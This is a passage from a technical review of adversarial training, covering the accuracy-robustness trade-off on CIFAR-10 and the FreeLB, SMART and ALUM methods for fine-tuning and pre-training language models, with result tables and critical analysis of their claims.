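Self-training improved both figures for both methods and removed about half of the loss in clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that self-training removed nearly all of this loss in a simpler regression problem. The last row of the table is an extension of VAT, which trains the network only to keep its predictions stable on the unlabelled images. It gained little robustness over plain TRADES and lost some clean accuracy. The network evidently needed guessed labels on the extra images as well as stability, which fits VAT's failure on Rotten Tomatoes.

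For some perturbations, adversarial training improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy rose from 94.6 to 95.0 percent, and accuracy under attack by rotation rose from 0.2 to 73.9 percent. Training on a single random rotation and shift gave 67.7 percent under attack, much closer to the adversarial result than random pixel noise comes. This is probably because a rotation with a shift has only three adjustable numbers, so random draws cover the possibilities fairly well, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates.

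### Whether well-separated classes remove the conflict

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image datasets contain no inherent conflict between the two. They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images, about seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031.

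Suppose all possible images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class. A perturbation smaller than ε leaves it less than ε from its own class and more than ε from every other, so the answer stays correct. This proof does not apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues because the normal distributions in that example overlap.

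The proof shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that training can find one. The nearest-member classifier requires every possible image of each class. Separation is also easy to achieve in the L∞ norm, because one very different pixel puts two images far apart, even if they belong to the same class. A new photograph of a dog may be far from every cat in the training set and just as far from every dog.

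Yang and colleagues' measurements of trained networks are better evidence. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8 percent clean and 93.5 percent robust accuracy on its training images, but 83.5 and 43.5 percent on test images. The network could therefore be both accurate and robust, but had difficulty generalising to new images. Adding dropout to TRADES with α = 3 raised clean accuracy from 85.55 to 86.43 percent and robust accuracy from 46.63 to 49.01 percent. This result and the gains from self-training suggest that much of the measured trade-off comes from overfitting.

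### The best figures on CIFAR-10

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary models with the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists for an L∞ budget of 8/255. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust listed model has 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5 percent clean accuracy. On average, the listed models are 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

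The top model uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024). After adversarial training, the technique suppresses small variations of each internal feature around its average, which makes attacks harder without reducing clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer has almost the same robust accuracy, 74.97 percent, and a higher clean accuracy, 95.76 percent. Both figures are well above those of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, even though AutoAttack is a harder test.

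Much of the progress comes from training on synthetic images made by diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still uses this approach, with TRADES as the loss on CIFAR-10. It adds a term that makes the classifier's internal features resemble those of the diffusion model, and both clean and robust accuracy improved further.

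Robust accuracy probably has a ceiling well below 100 percent. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74 percent robust accuracy. From many smaller runs, they estimated how robustness grows with model size, data and image quality, and predicted that it would level off near 90 percent. In a small study, people also scored about 90 percent on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the network, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fitted their original labels.

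This finding weakens the case that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is entirely avoidable. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that perturbations within the budget preserve the correct answer, but on CIFAR-10 perturbations within the standard budget sometimes change it. Yang and colleagues could not have detected this by measuring distances between existing images, because the problem occurs in altered images that no dataset contains.

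### Divergence penalties with very many classes

The tightness result for TRADES covers only two classes. Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, found that TRADES was unstable on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and often failed to converge. They blamed the KL divergence, which adds up a term for every class. On a typical image only a few classes have a substantial probability, but changes among the nearly 1,000 unlikely ones can dominate the penalty.

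For example, suppose a model gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining classes. If a perturbation lowers the top probability to 0.8 and raises the others in proportion, the divergence is 0.037. Now suppose the top probability stays at 0.9, but half of the unlikely classes fall to a tenth of their former probability and the other half gain what those classes lose. The divergence is then 0.083, more than twice as large, although the model is just as confident in its answer as before.

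The effect depends on how much probability the unlikely classes hold in total. If they shared 0.001 instead of 0.1, the second divergence would be a hundred times smaller. Any single unlikely class also has little influence on training, because the slope of the divergence with respect to that class's score, before conversion to probabilities, is the difference between its perturbed and clean probabilities. The explanation in *THAT* is therefore plausible for spread-out predictions and weaker for confident ones.

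Their alternative trains on the true labels of attacked images and compares internal features (vectors of 128 numbers) instead of class probabilities. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy from 50.81 percent under standard PGD training to 53.29 percent, and accuracy under a 1,000-step attack from 37.74 percent to 39.59 percent.

Fine-tuning a language model on MNLI, which has three classes, largely avoids the difficulty. It returns when the model predicts a token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, as in pre-training and in chat models. A sentence often has many reasonable continuations, so the less likely tokens can together hold a large share of the probability. A divergence penalty then also increases the loss for shifts between synonyms that would leave the meaning of the text unchanged.

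## FreeLB: using every step of the attack to train, 2019

PGD training with K attack steps needs K + 1 forward and backward passes for every update. Zhu and colleagues called the added run time "catastrophic" for large language models, although with the two or three steps they used, it multiplies run time by three or four. Their method, FreeLB (short for "free large-batch"), still adds most of that run time, but it gets more training from it by using a by-product of each attack step that PGD discards.

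### Two gradients from one backward pass

A backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the network, calculating how the loss depends on each layer's output. A small extra calculation at each layer gives the gradient for that layer's parameters, and continuing the pass to the input gives the gradient for the input. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the two gradients share most of their terms, so after computing one, getting the other takes little extra computation.

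In the logistic example, with weights (3, 4) and input (0.2, 0.1), the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −0.269. Multiplying this slope by the weights gives (−0.81, −1.08), the gradient used to attack the input, and multiplying it by the input gives (−0.054, −0.027), the gradient used to train the weights. PGD uses only the first gradient until the attack is over.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* introduced a method, now usually called FreeAT, that uses both gradients. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, and after each pass it updates θ with one gradient and δ with the other. To keep total computation the same, it divides the number of passes through the dataset by the number of replays. On CIFAR-10 with eight replays, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Accuracy was 46.8 percent under a 20-step attack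 and 86.0 percent on clean images, compared with 45.8 and 87.3 percent for PGD. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4 out of 255, two-step PGD was about four points more accurate on both clean and attacked images but took three and a half times as long. Researchers still use FreeAT to train robust image models, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

FreeAT's weakness is that it updates θ and δ at the same time. The new δ is chosen to raise the loss for the old θ, and the new θ to lower the loss for the old δ, so neither is quite matched to the other's new value. Zhu and colleagues call this the stale-gradient problem and expect it to get worse as the steps get larger.

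*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2019) avoided it by holding θ fixed until the attack had finished. Its method, YOPO, also reduces the computation each attack step needs. A perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, so the gradient for δ is the product of the loss's gradient with respect to that layer's output, which takes a full pass to compute, and the layer's own derivative, which takes very little computation. YOPO-m-n computes the first factor, reuses it for n steps, and repeats this m times. It then sums the parameter gradients from the m rounds and makes one update.

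On CIFAR-10, YOPO-5-3 matched ten-step PGD (48.0 percent accuracy under attack against 47.0) after training for 476 minutes instead of 2,713. Only part of this speedup comes from the faster attack, which needs fewer full passes per update and accounts for a factor of about 2.2. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from training for 40 epochs instead of 105.

Zhu and colleagues called the reasons for the frozen factor's success "obscure" and pointed out that the theory behind it assumes a smoother loss than ReLU networks have. (*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) later supplied a convergence analysis.) They also noticed that if the first layer is linear, its derivative never changes, so the n steps that reuse the frozen factor all point the same way and amount to one step n times as long. Without those steps, YOPO is very nearly the same as FreeLB.

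### The algorithm

FreeLB perturbs the word embeddings x, a matrix with one row for each token, and leaves the other parts of the input, such as the vectors that mark each token's position, alone. It measures δ by the Frobenius norm, which is the L2 norm of the matrix read as one long vector. As in the work of Miyato and colleagues, one budget therefore covers the whole text. For each batch:

1. Draw every coordinate of δ at random between −ε/√N and ε/√N, where N is the number of coordinates. Set a running total of parameter gradients to zero.
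2. Run one forward and one backward pass at x + δ, and add 1/K of the parameter gradient to the total.
3. Take the gradient g with respect to δ from the same backward pass, and move the perturbation: δ ← Π[ δ + η g/‖g‖_F ].
4. Go back to step 2 until there have been K passes.
5. Update θ once, using the total.

Dividing g by its length makes every attack step exactly η long, even when the raw gradients are tiny, as they often are in fine-tuning because the model is so confident.

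FreeLB trains at the perturbations δ₀ to δ_{K−1} and never uses δ_K, the result of the K-th attack step. K-step PGD trains only at δ_K, so it needs K + 1 passes per update, while FreeLB needs K. FreeLB is "free" only relative to PGD, since it still takes K times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) dropped it for that reason when moving to a larger model.

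Zhu and colleagues also did not normalise the embeddings, so the model can weaken the perturbations by scaling its embeddings up, which Miyato and colleagues had prevented. This is probably a minor problem here because fine-tuning is short and uses small learning rates, but without normalisation, a perturbation budget chosen for one model is a poor guide to the right budget for another.

The FreeLB experiments on eight GLUE tasks used K = 2 or 3 attack steps, perturbation budgets from 0.15 to 0.6 and step sizes from 0.025 to 0.15. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) still ran FreeLB as a baseline, with K = 3 and the same range of budgets.

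With these settings, the random start makes up a surprisingly large part of the perturbation. Its typical length is ε/√3, or 0.58ε. On RTE, where ε is 0.15 and η is 0.03, that is 0.087, while the attack has added at most 0.06 by the last pass that contributes to training. The random part is longer but raises the loss much less, because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Since the two parts are also nearly perpendicular to each other, their combined length is about 0.105, well below ε. The combined length is below ε on the other seven tasks too. The projection in step 3 should therefore almost never change a perturbation that the model trains on, and ε mainly sets the size of the random start.

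### What the average optimises

Write I_t for the set of perturbations that lie within ηt of the random start δ₀ and also within the budget. FreeLB approximately solves

min over θ of E[ (1/K) Σₜ max over δ ∈ I_t of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ],  t = 0, …, K − 1

At t = 0 the set contains only δ₀, so the first term is the loss under random noise. Each later term is the worst-case loss over a somewhat larger region. Random noise supplies half of the training signal when K = 2 and a third when K = 3.

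The average of the K gradients is also the gradient for a batch K times as large, containing K perturbed copies of each example, which is where the "large-batch" in FreeLB's name comes from. Unlike an ordinary larger batch, this one adds no new sentences, so it doesn't give a steadier estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset.

The logistic example shows how the result differs from PGD. Start at δ = 0, use L2 steps of 0.05 with a budget of 0.1, and set K = 3:

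| Pass | Perturbation | Score | Loss | Gradient for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.313 | (−0.054, −0.027) |
| 2 | (−0.03, −0.04) | 0.75 | 0.387 | (−0.055, −0.019) |
| 3 | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | 0.474 | (−0.053, −0.008) |
| FreeLB's average | | | 0.391 | (−0.054, −0.018) |

A third attack step would lengthen the perturbation to 0.15, but the projection returns it to 0.1, so three-step PGD trains only on the third row. Ordinary training uses only the first row. The first weight grows by almost the same amount under all three methods. FreeLB raises the second weight, which belongs to the feature that the attacker can nearly erase, less than ordinary training does but more than twice as much as PGD does. With the same budget, FreeLB is therefore a milder form of adversarial training than PGD.

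### Keeping the dropout mask

RoBERTa uses dropout during fine-tuning, which switches off a set of units, called the mask, on each forward pass. A new mask in effect makes a new network. If FreeLB drew a new mask on each of its K passes, it would compute an attack step for one network and then train a different one on the result. This is the same stale-gradient problem as in FreeAT, except that the mask changes instead of θ.

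Zhu and colleagues therefore draw one mask per batch and keep it for all K passes. Dropout still regularises training, because the next batch gets a new mask. A similar problem arose with images in *Fast AdvProp* (2022), where reusing gradients at first made training unstable. *Fast AdvProp* tentatively attributes this to a mismatch in batch normalisation, which used different statistics during the attack and during training.

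### Results on GLUE

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times with each method, changing only the random seed. These are their median scores on three development sets, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.61 (1.7) | 67.57 (1.3) | 90.69 (0.5) |
| PGD | 87.41 (0.9) | 69.67 (1.2) | 90.93 (0.2) |
| FreeAT | 86.69 (15) | 68.80 (1.3) | 90.69 (0.4) |
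| YOPO-3-2 | 87.05 (1.4) | 70.40 (0.9) | 90.44 (0.6) |
| YOPO-3-3 | 87.05 (0.2) | 69.91 (1.2) | 90.69 (0.4) |
| FreeLB, new mask each pass | 87.14 (1.3) | 69.31 (1.2) | 90.93 (0.7) |
| FreeLB, same mask | 88.13 (1.2) | 71.12 (0.9) | 91.42 (0.7) |

FreeAT's spread of 15 on RTE comes from one run in five that failed to converge.

Keeping the mask accounts for between two fifths and two thirds of FreeLB's improvement over ordinary training. With five runs each, only the difference on CoLA is clearly larger than chance would explain; on RTE it amounts to about three sentence pairs. When the mask changes, FreeLB is no better than PGD on any of the three tasks. Zhu and colleagues write that they kept the mask in all experiments with RoBERTa, which presumably includes the PGD runs. If the PGD runs changed masks, the mask alone could account for FreeLB's lead over PGD.

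Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on eight tasks, and FreeLB had the highest median score on all of them. Its margin over PGD was mostly small, about 0.1 points on each of the three largest datasets and 1.45 on CoLA. Luck is unlikely to explain a lead on all eight tasks, but tuning might. They searched for the best ε, η and K for FreeLB on each task, then used the same step size and number of steps for PGD and FreeAT, which may have suited FreeLB better. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such settings to adjust.

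For YOPO, the FreeLB paper treated everything up to the end of the first transformer block as the "first layer", so that the first-layer steps would not collapse into one long step, and divided the step size by n. These steps did not help. On the other five tasks, with the step size undivided, YOPO came close to FreeLB on most but never outperformed it.

On the GLUE test set, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. RTE rose from 66.4 to 70.1 and CoLA from 52.1 to 54.5, while accuracy on MRPC fell from 84.8 to 83.5. The baselines are BERT's originally published scores, so differences in fine-tuning may account for part of the change. With RoBERTa-large, an ensemble of seven models per task scored 88.8, compared with 88.5 for RoBERTa's own entry. FreeLB also raised the development scores of ALBERT, a stronger relative of BERT, by 0.1 to 1.7 points on each of the eight tasks.

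On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, FreeLB's advantage was much smaller on the test set than on the development set. FreeLB raised development accuracy from 77.56 to 78.81 percent, but the model that scored 78.81 reached only 71.84 percent on the test set. The best FreeLB model on the test set reached 72.2 percent, compared with 72.1 for a published RoBERTa result.

The gains were generally largest on CoLA and RTE, which have few training examples, and only 0.3 to 0.4 points on the three datasets with more than 100,000 examples. One would expect a regulariser to help most on small datasets, although MRPC, which is also small, gained only 0.7 points.

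### How much the loss rises around each input

FreeLB is supposed to work by making the model less sensitive to small shifts of the embeddings. To check, Zhu and colleagues measured the largest increase in loss that any perturbation within a budget could cause:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) − ℓ(θ, x, y)

They searched for it with 2,000 PGD steps. Searches from 100 random starts ended at almost the same value, so the search was probably reliable. They kept only examples that every model classified correctly. For each one, they shrank the budget until a reference model, here the one trained with FreeLB, made no mistakes anywhere inside it. The table gives median losses in units of 0.0001. The "factor" column is the median perturbed loss divided by the median clean loss.

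| Task | Training | Clean loss | Largest increase | Factor | Development score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 86.69 |
| | PGD | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 87.41 |
| | FreeLB | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 89.21 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 5.2 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 69.91 |
| | PGD | 436.1 | 128.2 | 1.3 | 70.84 |
| | FreeLB | 7.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 71.40 |
| MRPC | Ordinary | 19 | 102 | 6.4 | 91.67 |
| | PGD | 54 | 57 | 2.1 | 91.17 |
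| | FreeLB | 27 | 36 | 2.3 | 91.17 |

FreeLB has the smallest increase in loss on every task, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it makes models more robust in the embedding space than PGD does. But the raw increase is misleading when models differ in confidence. The loss on a confident prediction is roughly e^(−score), so lowering the score by a fixed amount multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, and the raw increase is larger when the loss starts higher. On CoLA, the loss rose twenty times as much with PGD as with ordinary training, but PGD's clean loss was already 84 times as high, so the perturbation multiplied it by a smaller factor. Judged by these factors, which are rough because they come from medians, both kinds of adversarial training made the models clearly less sensitive, with little difference between the two.

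The median also doesn't reflect the examples that an attacker would look for. For the ordinary RTE model, the median increase in loss is 0.0005, which lowers the probability of the correct answer by about a twentieth of a percentage point. The standard deviation is 1.5, about 3,000 times the median, so a few examples must be very easy to disturb. Which of the two methods does better on those examples depends on the reference model. With FreeLB as the reference for RTE, the standard deviation is 0.16 for FreeLB and 1.0 for PGD. With PGD as the reference, it is 1.1 for FreeLB and 0.18 for PGD.

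Zhu and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the models' accuracy. That is true on RTE and CoLA, but on MRPC the ordinary model was the least robust of the three and also the most accurate, by two sentence pairs. Three tasks are too few to establish that robustness in the embedding space improves accuracy. The measurements also don't cover robustness to changed words, which researchers tested later, partly with a modified version called FreeLB++.

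### The argument from invariance

Zhu and colleagues use a theorem from *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) to explain why training at several points along the attack should generalise better than training only at the end. If a classifier gives exactly the same output under T different transformations of its input, the upper bound on its generalisation error (the gap between its error on training data and on new data) can be smaller by a factor of √T. FreeLB encourages the model to ignore up to K perturbations of different sizes and PGD only one, so FreeLB should generalise better.

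The theorem's bound grows with the square root of the number of balls of radius r needed to cover all possible inputs. More balls mean more distinct cases to learn. For example, a 16 by 16 pixel image can be shifted, with wraparound, to 256 positions. If the shifted copies are far enough apart, covering them all takes 256 times as many balls as covering the unshifted images. A classifier that ignores shifts has to learn only the unshifted images, so its bound is 16 times smaller.

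For the theorem to apply, images under two different shifts must be more than 2r apart, where r is half the margin by which the classifier separates the classes. Sokolić and colleagues note that if one ball already covers an input and its transformed copies, ignoring the transformation does not reduce the number of balls needed. FreeLB's perturbations are much more like copies inside one ball than like an image shifted across the frame. On RTE, successive perturbations are 0.03 apart, and all of them are meant to be too small to change the meaning of the text. The theorem also requires exact invariance and fixed transformations, while FreeLB only encourages invariance and its perturbations change with the model during training. Even if the theorem applied, three perturbations would improve the bound by a factor of 1.7, and a smaller bound on the error does not guarantee a lower error.

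A simpler objection is that every region I_t lies inside the ball that PGD searches. If a model's worst loss over that ball is low, its loss is also low at every point FreeLB uses, so a perfect solution to PGD's problem would already include all of FreeLB's invariance. FreeLB can gain only where PGD falls short of that solution. PGD may well fall short with two or three attack steps, since earlier work on images, which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that PGD training with few steps leaves a very uneven loss around each input.

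The logistic example suggests a more modest explanation, that FreeLB does better because its average includes points close to the original text, which disturbs ordinary training less. Running PGD with a smaller budget, or mixing in the clean loss, would test this. Zhu and colleagues compared the methods only at a shared step size and number of steps, so their results cannot separate the benefit of averaging from that of a weaker attack.

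## SMART and ALUM: the smoothness term in fine-tuning and pre-training

FreeLB looks for perturbations that raise the loss against the true label. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) instead applied the smoothness term of virtual adversarial training to fine-tuning language models, in order to reduce overfitting. A model with hundreds of millions of parameters can fit a few thousand labelled examples in many ways, and aggressive updates can erase what it learned in pre-training. Earlier remedies, such as freezing some layers or unfreezing them one at a time, needed a lot of tuning. SMART adds two penalties to the loss, one for predictions that change when the input shifts slightly and one for predictions that change too fast as the parameters move. ALUM, from a Microsoft group that included four of the SMART researchers, then applied the first penalty during pre-training.

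### SMART's two penalties

The first part of the objective is the task loss plus a smoothness term:

min over θ of E[ ℓ(θ, x, y) + α max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of S( p(·|x + δ, θ), p(·|x, θ) ) ]

For classification, S is the symmetrised KL divergence:

S(p, q) = KL[p ‖ q] + KL[q ‖ p]

For regression, where the model outputs a single number, S is the squared difference between the two outputs. GLUE has one such task, STS-B, in which the model rates how similar two sentences are. Jiang and colleagues credit the smoothness term to earlier work, including VAT and TRADES. Their contribution was to use it in fine-tuning a pre-trained language model.

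With two classes, S is the change in probability multiplied by the change in score. In the logistic example, a perturbation of length 0.1 towards the decision boundary lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.5 and the probability from 0.731 to 0.622. S is therefore 0.109 × 0.5 = 0.054, compared with 0.026 for the one-way divergence. For small perturbations, the two terms of S are nearly equal, so making the divergence symmetric has about the same effect as doubling α.

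The second penalty comes from proximal point methods, which replace one hard minimisation with a series of easier ones, each with a charge for moving far from the previous solution. The ordinary version charges for the squared distance between the old and new parameters. The Bregman version in SMART charges for the difference between their predictions on unaltered inputs:

μ E[ S( p(·|x, θ), p(·|x, θ̃) ) ]

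This is a better measure of what training has changed, because some parameters affect the output far more than others. θ̃ is a moving average of earlier parameters, starting from the pre-trained model. After each update it becomes βθ̃ + (1 − β)θ. β is 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 afterwards, so θ̃ averages over roughly the last 100 updates at first and the last 1,000 later. Mean Teacher, the image method that did about as well as VAT on house numbers, also takes its targets from a moving average of parameters.

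The averaging matters more than the derivation suggests. In theory, each round of the proximal method solves its own minimisation problem, but in the experiments each round was a single update. If the penalty compared the current model with the parameters just before that update, the two predictions would be identical, so S would be at its minimum of zero and its gradient would also be zero. Apart from the effects of dropout, the penalty would do nothing. Comparing with an older average avoids this because the two predictions generally differ.

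On small datasets, that average stays close to the starting point. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so six passes through it in batches of 32 make roughly 470 updates, after which the original parameters still have a weight of about two fifths in θ̃. Those parameters include a new output layer that has not yet learned the task, so the early targets contain little information about the right answers. The penalty therefore probably works mainly by slowing training.

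One training step runs as follows:

1. Give each coordinate of δ a random value from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10⁻⁵.
2. Compute the gradient g of S with respect to δ and divide it by its largest absolute coordinate. Then move the perturbation: δ ← Π[ δ + η g/‖g‖∞ ], with η = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁵.
3. Update θ once on the sum of the task loss, the smoothness term and the proximal penalty. Jiang and colleagues set μ to 1 and chose α from 1, 3 and 5.
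4. Update the moving average θ̃.

This takes about three times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning, as VAT does, plus a forward pass through the averaged model.

### SMART on GLUE

Jiang and colleagues reported these scores on the development sets. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The FreeLB figures come from Zhu and colleagues.

| Model and training | RTE | CoLA | MNLI | QNLI |
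|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 63.5 | 54.7 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
| BERT-base, SMART | 71.2 | 59.1 | 85.6 | 91.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary | 86.6 | 68.0 | 90.2 | 94.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | 88.1 | 71.1 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, SMART | 92.0 | 70.6 | 91.1 | 95.6 |

SMART improved BERT-base on all eight tasks, with the largest gains on the small ones. On MNLI, the gain was larger for genres absent from the training data (from 84.4 to 86.0 percent) than for familiar ones. With RoBERTa-large, SMART did better than FreeLB on most tasks but slightly worse on CoLA and on QQP, the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

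The large gain on RTE did not carry over to the test set, where a single RoBERTa-large model trained with SMART scored 87.9 percent, compared with 88.2 for RoBERTa's own entry and 88.7 for FreeLB's. The comparison is a little unfair to SMART, because the other two entries were ensembles. But SMART's score of 92.0 on the 276 development examples was probably due in part to the choice of settings on that set, since the score fell by 4.1 points on the 3,000 test examples.

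Across the full benchmark's test sets, the single SMART model scored 88.4, just below RoBERTa's ensemble at 88.5. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as RoBERTa-large, scored 89.7, which is 1.3 points above the single SMART model. Another entry combined SMART with MT-DNN, a method that trains one model on several tasks at once. It scored 89.9, the highest on the leaderboard in December 2019, but it also used data augmentation and ensembles for some tasks.

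On RTE, SMART's regularisation helped BERT-base make better use of scarce data, but multi-task training helped more by adding related data. The model scored 63.5 with ordinary fine-tuning, 71.2 with SMART, 79.1 with multi-task training (MT-DNN) and 81.2 with both. The multi-task mixture included MNLI, which is nearly the same task as RTE and has more than 150 times as many examples.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at MNLI examples that five people had labelled. SMART improved on ordinary fine-tuning most where the five disagreed, and its predicted probabilities were closer to the spread of their answers. Its penalty on abrupt changes in the prediction may well explain this, because it discourages the model from being very confident near a decision boundary.

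### SMART on ANLI

For robustness, Jiang and colleagues turned to ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool earlier models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on ANLI together with three other inference datasets. These are the test accuracies in percent, with the baseline taken from Nie and colleagues:

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 |
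| SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |

Nearly all the gain came from the third round. With ANLI as the only training data, overall accuracy rose from 51.9 to 56.9 percent.

The baseline in this table is uncertain. The same paper's text reports that SMART gained 3.4 points on the development set and 7.4 on the test set, which would put the baseline's accuracy at 53.7 on the development set and 49.7 on the test set. The ALUM paper lists the two numbers that way. Either way, SMART gained at least 3.4 points on one of the two sets, so 3.4 is the safer figure to quote.

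### What the ablation attributes to the smoothness term

Jiang and colleagues then removed each penalty in turn, using BERT-base:

| Training | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 91.7 | 71.2 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| Without the smoothness term | 84.8 | 91.3 | 70.8 | 90.8 | 92.8 |
| Without the proximal penalty | 85.4 | 91.6 | 71.2 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

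On MNLI, the smoothness term accounts for most of the gain. It adds 0.9 points by itself and 0.8 on top of the proximal penalty, where 0.8 points is about 80 of nearly 10,000 sentence pairs. The proximal penalty adds 0.3 points by itself and 0.2 on top of the smoothness term. The two effects are roughly additive, as one would expect if the penalties helped in different ways.

On RTE, by contrast, the proximal penalty alone raised accuracy by 7.3 points, the smoothness term alone by 7.7, and both together by 7.7. Removing the adversarial part of SMART therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, or one sentence pair out of 276. Nearly all of the jump from 63.5 to 71.2, the most striking result in the paper, remains without any perturbation, so it should not be credited to the adversarial term. MRPC shows the same pattern in milder form, and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, every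 difference is tiny.

The overlap on RTE has at least two possible explanations. Fine-tuning on so few examples may go wrong in a way that any sensible restraint prevents, or the ordinary run may have been a poor one. Its score of 63.5 does look low, since the published score of BERT-base on the RTE test set is 66.4. Repeated runs would help to decide between the two, because RTE scores vary by a point or two with the random seed even for RoBERTa-large, but the ablation gives only one figure for each setting.

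The ablation also doesn't show how much the adversarial direction contributes, because removing the smoothness term removes both the perturbation and the penalty on changed predictions. A run with random perturbations and the same penalty would show this, but the experiment doesn't include one.

### ALUM, line by line

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper that introduced ALUM, keeps SMART's smoothness term and drops the proximal penalty, which Liu and colleagues found costly in training time. The objective is again a task loss plus α times the worst change in the model's own prediction. The printed algorithm has these steps for each batch:

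1. Draw δ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 10⁻⁵.
2. Compute the gradient g, with respect to δ, of the loss that compares the prediction at x + δ with the prediction at x.
3. Move the perturbation: δ ← Π[ δ + ηg ], where Π clips every coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times.
4. Compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to θ, and add α times the gradient of the comparison loss at the final δ.
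5. Take an ordinary training step with the sum.

ALUM uses the same values as SMART, with ε = 10⁻⁵, η = 10⁻³ and K = 1. Their attacks differ only in step 3, where ALUM uses the raw gradient and SMART first divides it by its largest coordinate.

In fine-tuning, y is the task label, and in pre-training it is the set of words that the model has to restore. BERT's usual recipe selects 15 percent of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask and trains the model to predict the originals. Liu and colleagues raised that share in steps from 5 to 25 percent over the course of pre-training because this made training more stable.

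### Why the model's own prediction suits masked words

A masked word often has several plausible answers. Suppose the hidden word in "The film was …" is "good", and the model gives "good" a probability of 0.4, "great" 0.3, "fine" 0.2 and all other words combined 0.1. An attack on the true label can use any perturbation that makes "good" less likely. If a perturbation moves 0.1 of probability from "good" to "great", the loss rises by 0.29, the same amount as if the 0.1 had gone to words that make no sense. Training against such attacks pushes the model to keep the probability of "good" high throughout the neighbourhood, although another film review might well have had "great" there.

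The smoothness term compares the model's whole output distribution at the perturbed input with the one at x, and is zero if all three words keep their original probabilities. A shift from "good" to "great" gives a divergence of 0.029, and a shift from "good" to the other words gives 0.046. The penalty is therefore lower when probability moves between synonyms, and the term doesn't require the model to be certain of one word.

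Liu and colleagues write that the virtual version worked better than ordinary adversarial training, especially where labels may be noisy, and that pre-training benefited from a larger α. They used α = 10 for pre-training and α = 1 for fine-tuning, but they support neither claim with figures for ordinary adversarial training or other values of α. A smaller α for fine-tuning is still sensible, because the labels are usually right and a large smoothness term may outweigh them, as seems to have happened to VAT on Rotten Tomatoes.

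### Switching halfway, and a control with equal time

Pre-training already takes more compute than any other stage, so Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base normally for the first 500,000 steps and added the smoothness term only for the last 500,000. Smoothing is also of little use early in training, when the model's predictions are still poor targets. On MNLI, the adversarial model began to outperform the ordinary one soon after the switch, and the gap was still growing when training ended.

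Extra computation alone might produce such a gain, so they trained a control model, without perturbations, for 1.6 million steps. They say this took about as long as the adversarial run. Their own description of an adversarial step as taking "1.5 times longer" is ambiguous, but the two run times match if such a step takes 2.2 times as long as an ordinary one. If the true ratio is lower, the control had the advantage. All three models then went through the same ordinary fine-tuning. The scores are F1 for the versions of SQuAD and accuracy for the rest:

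| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
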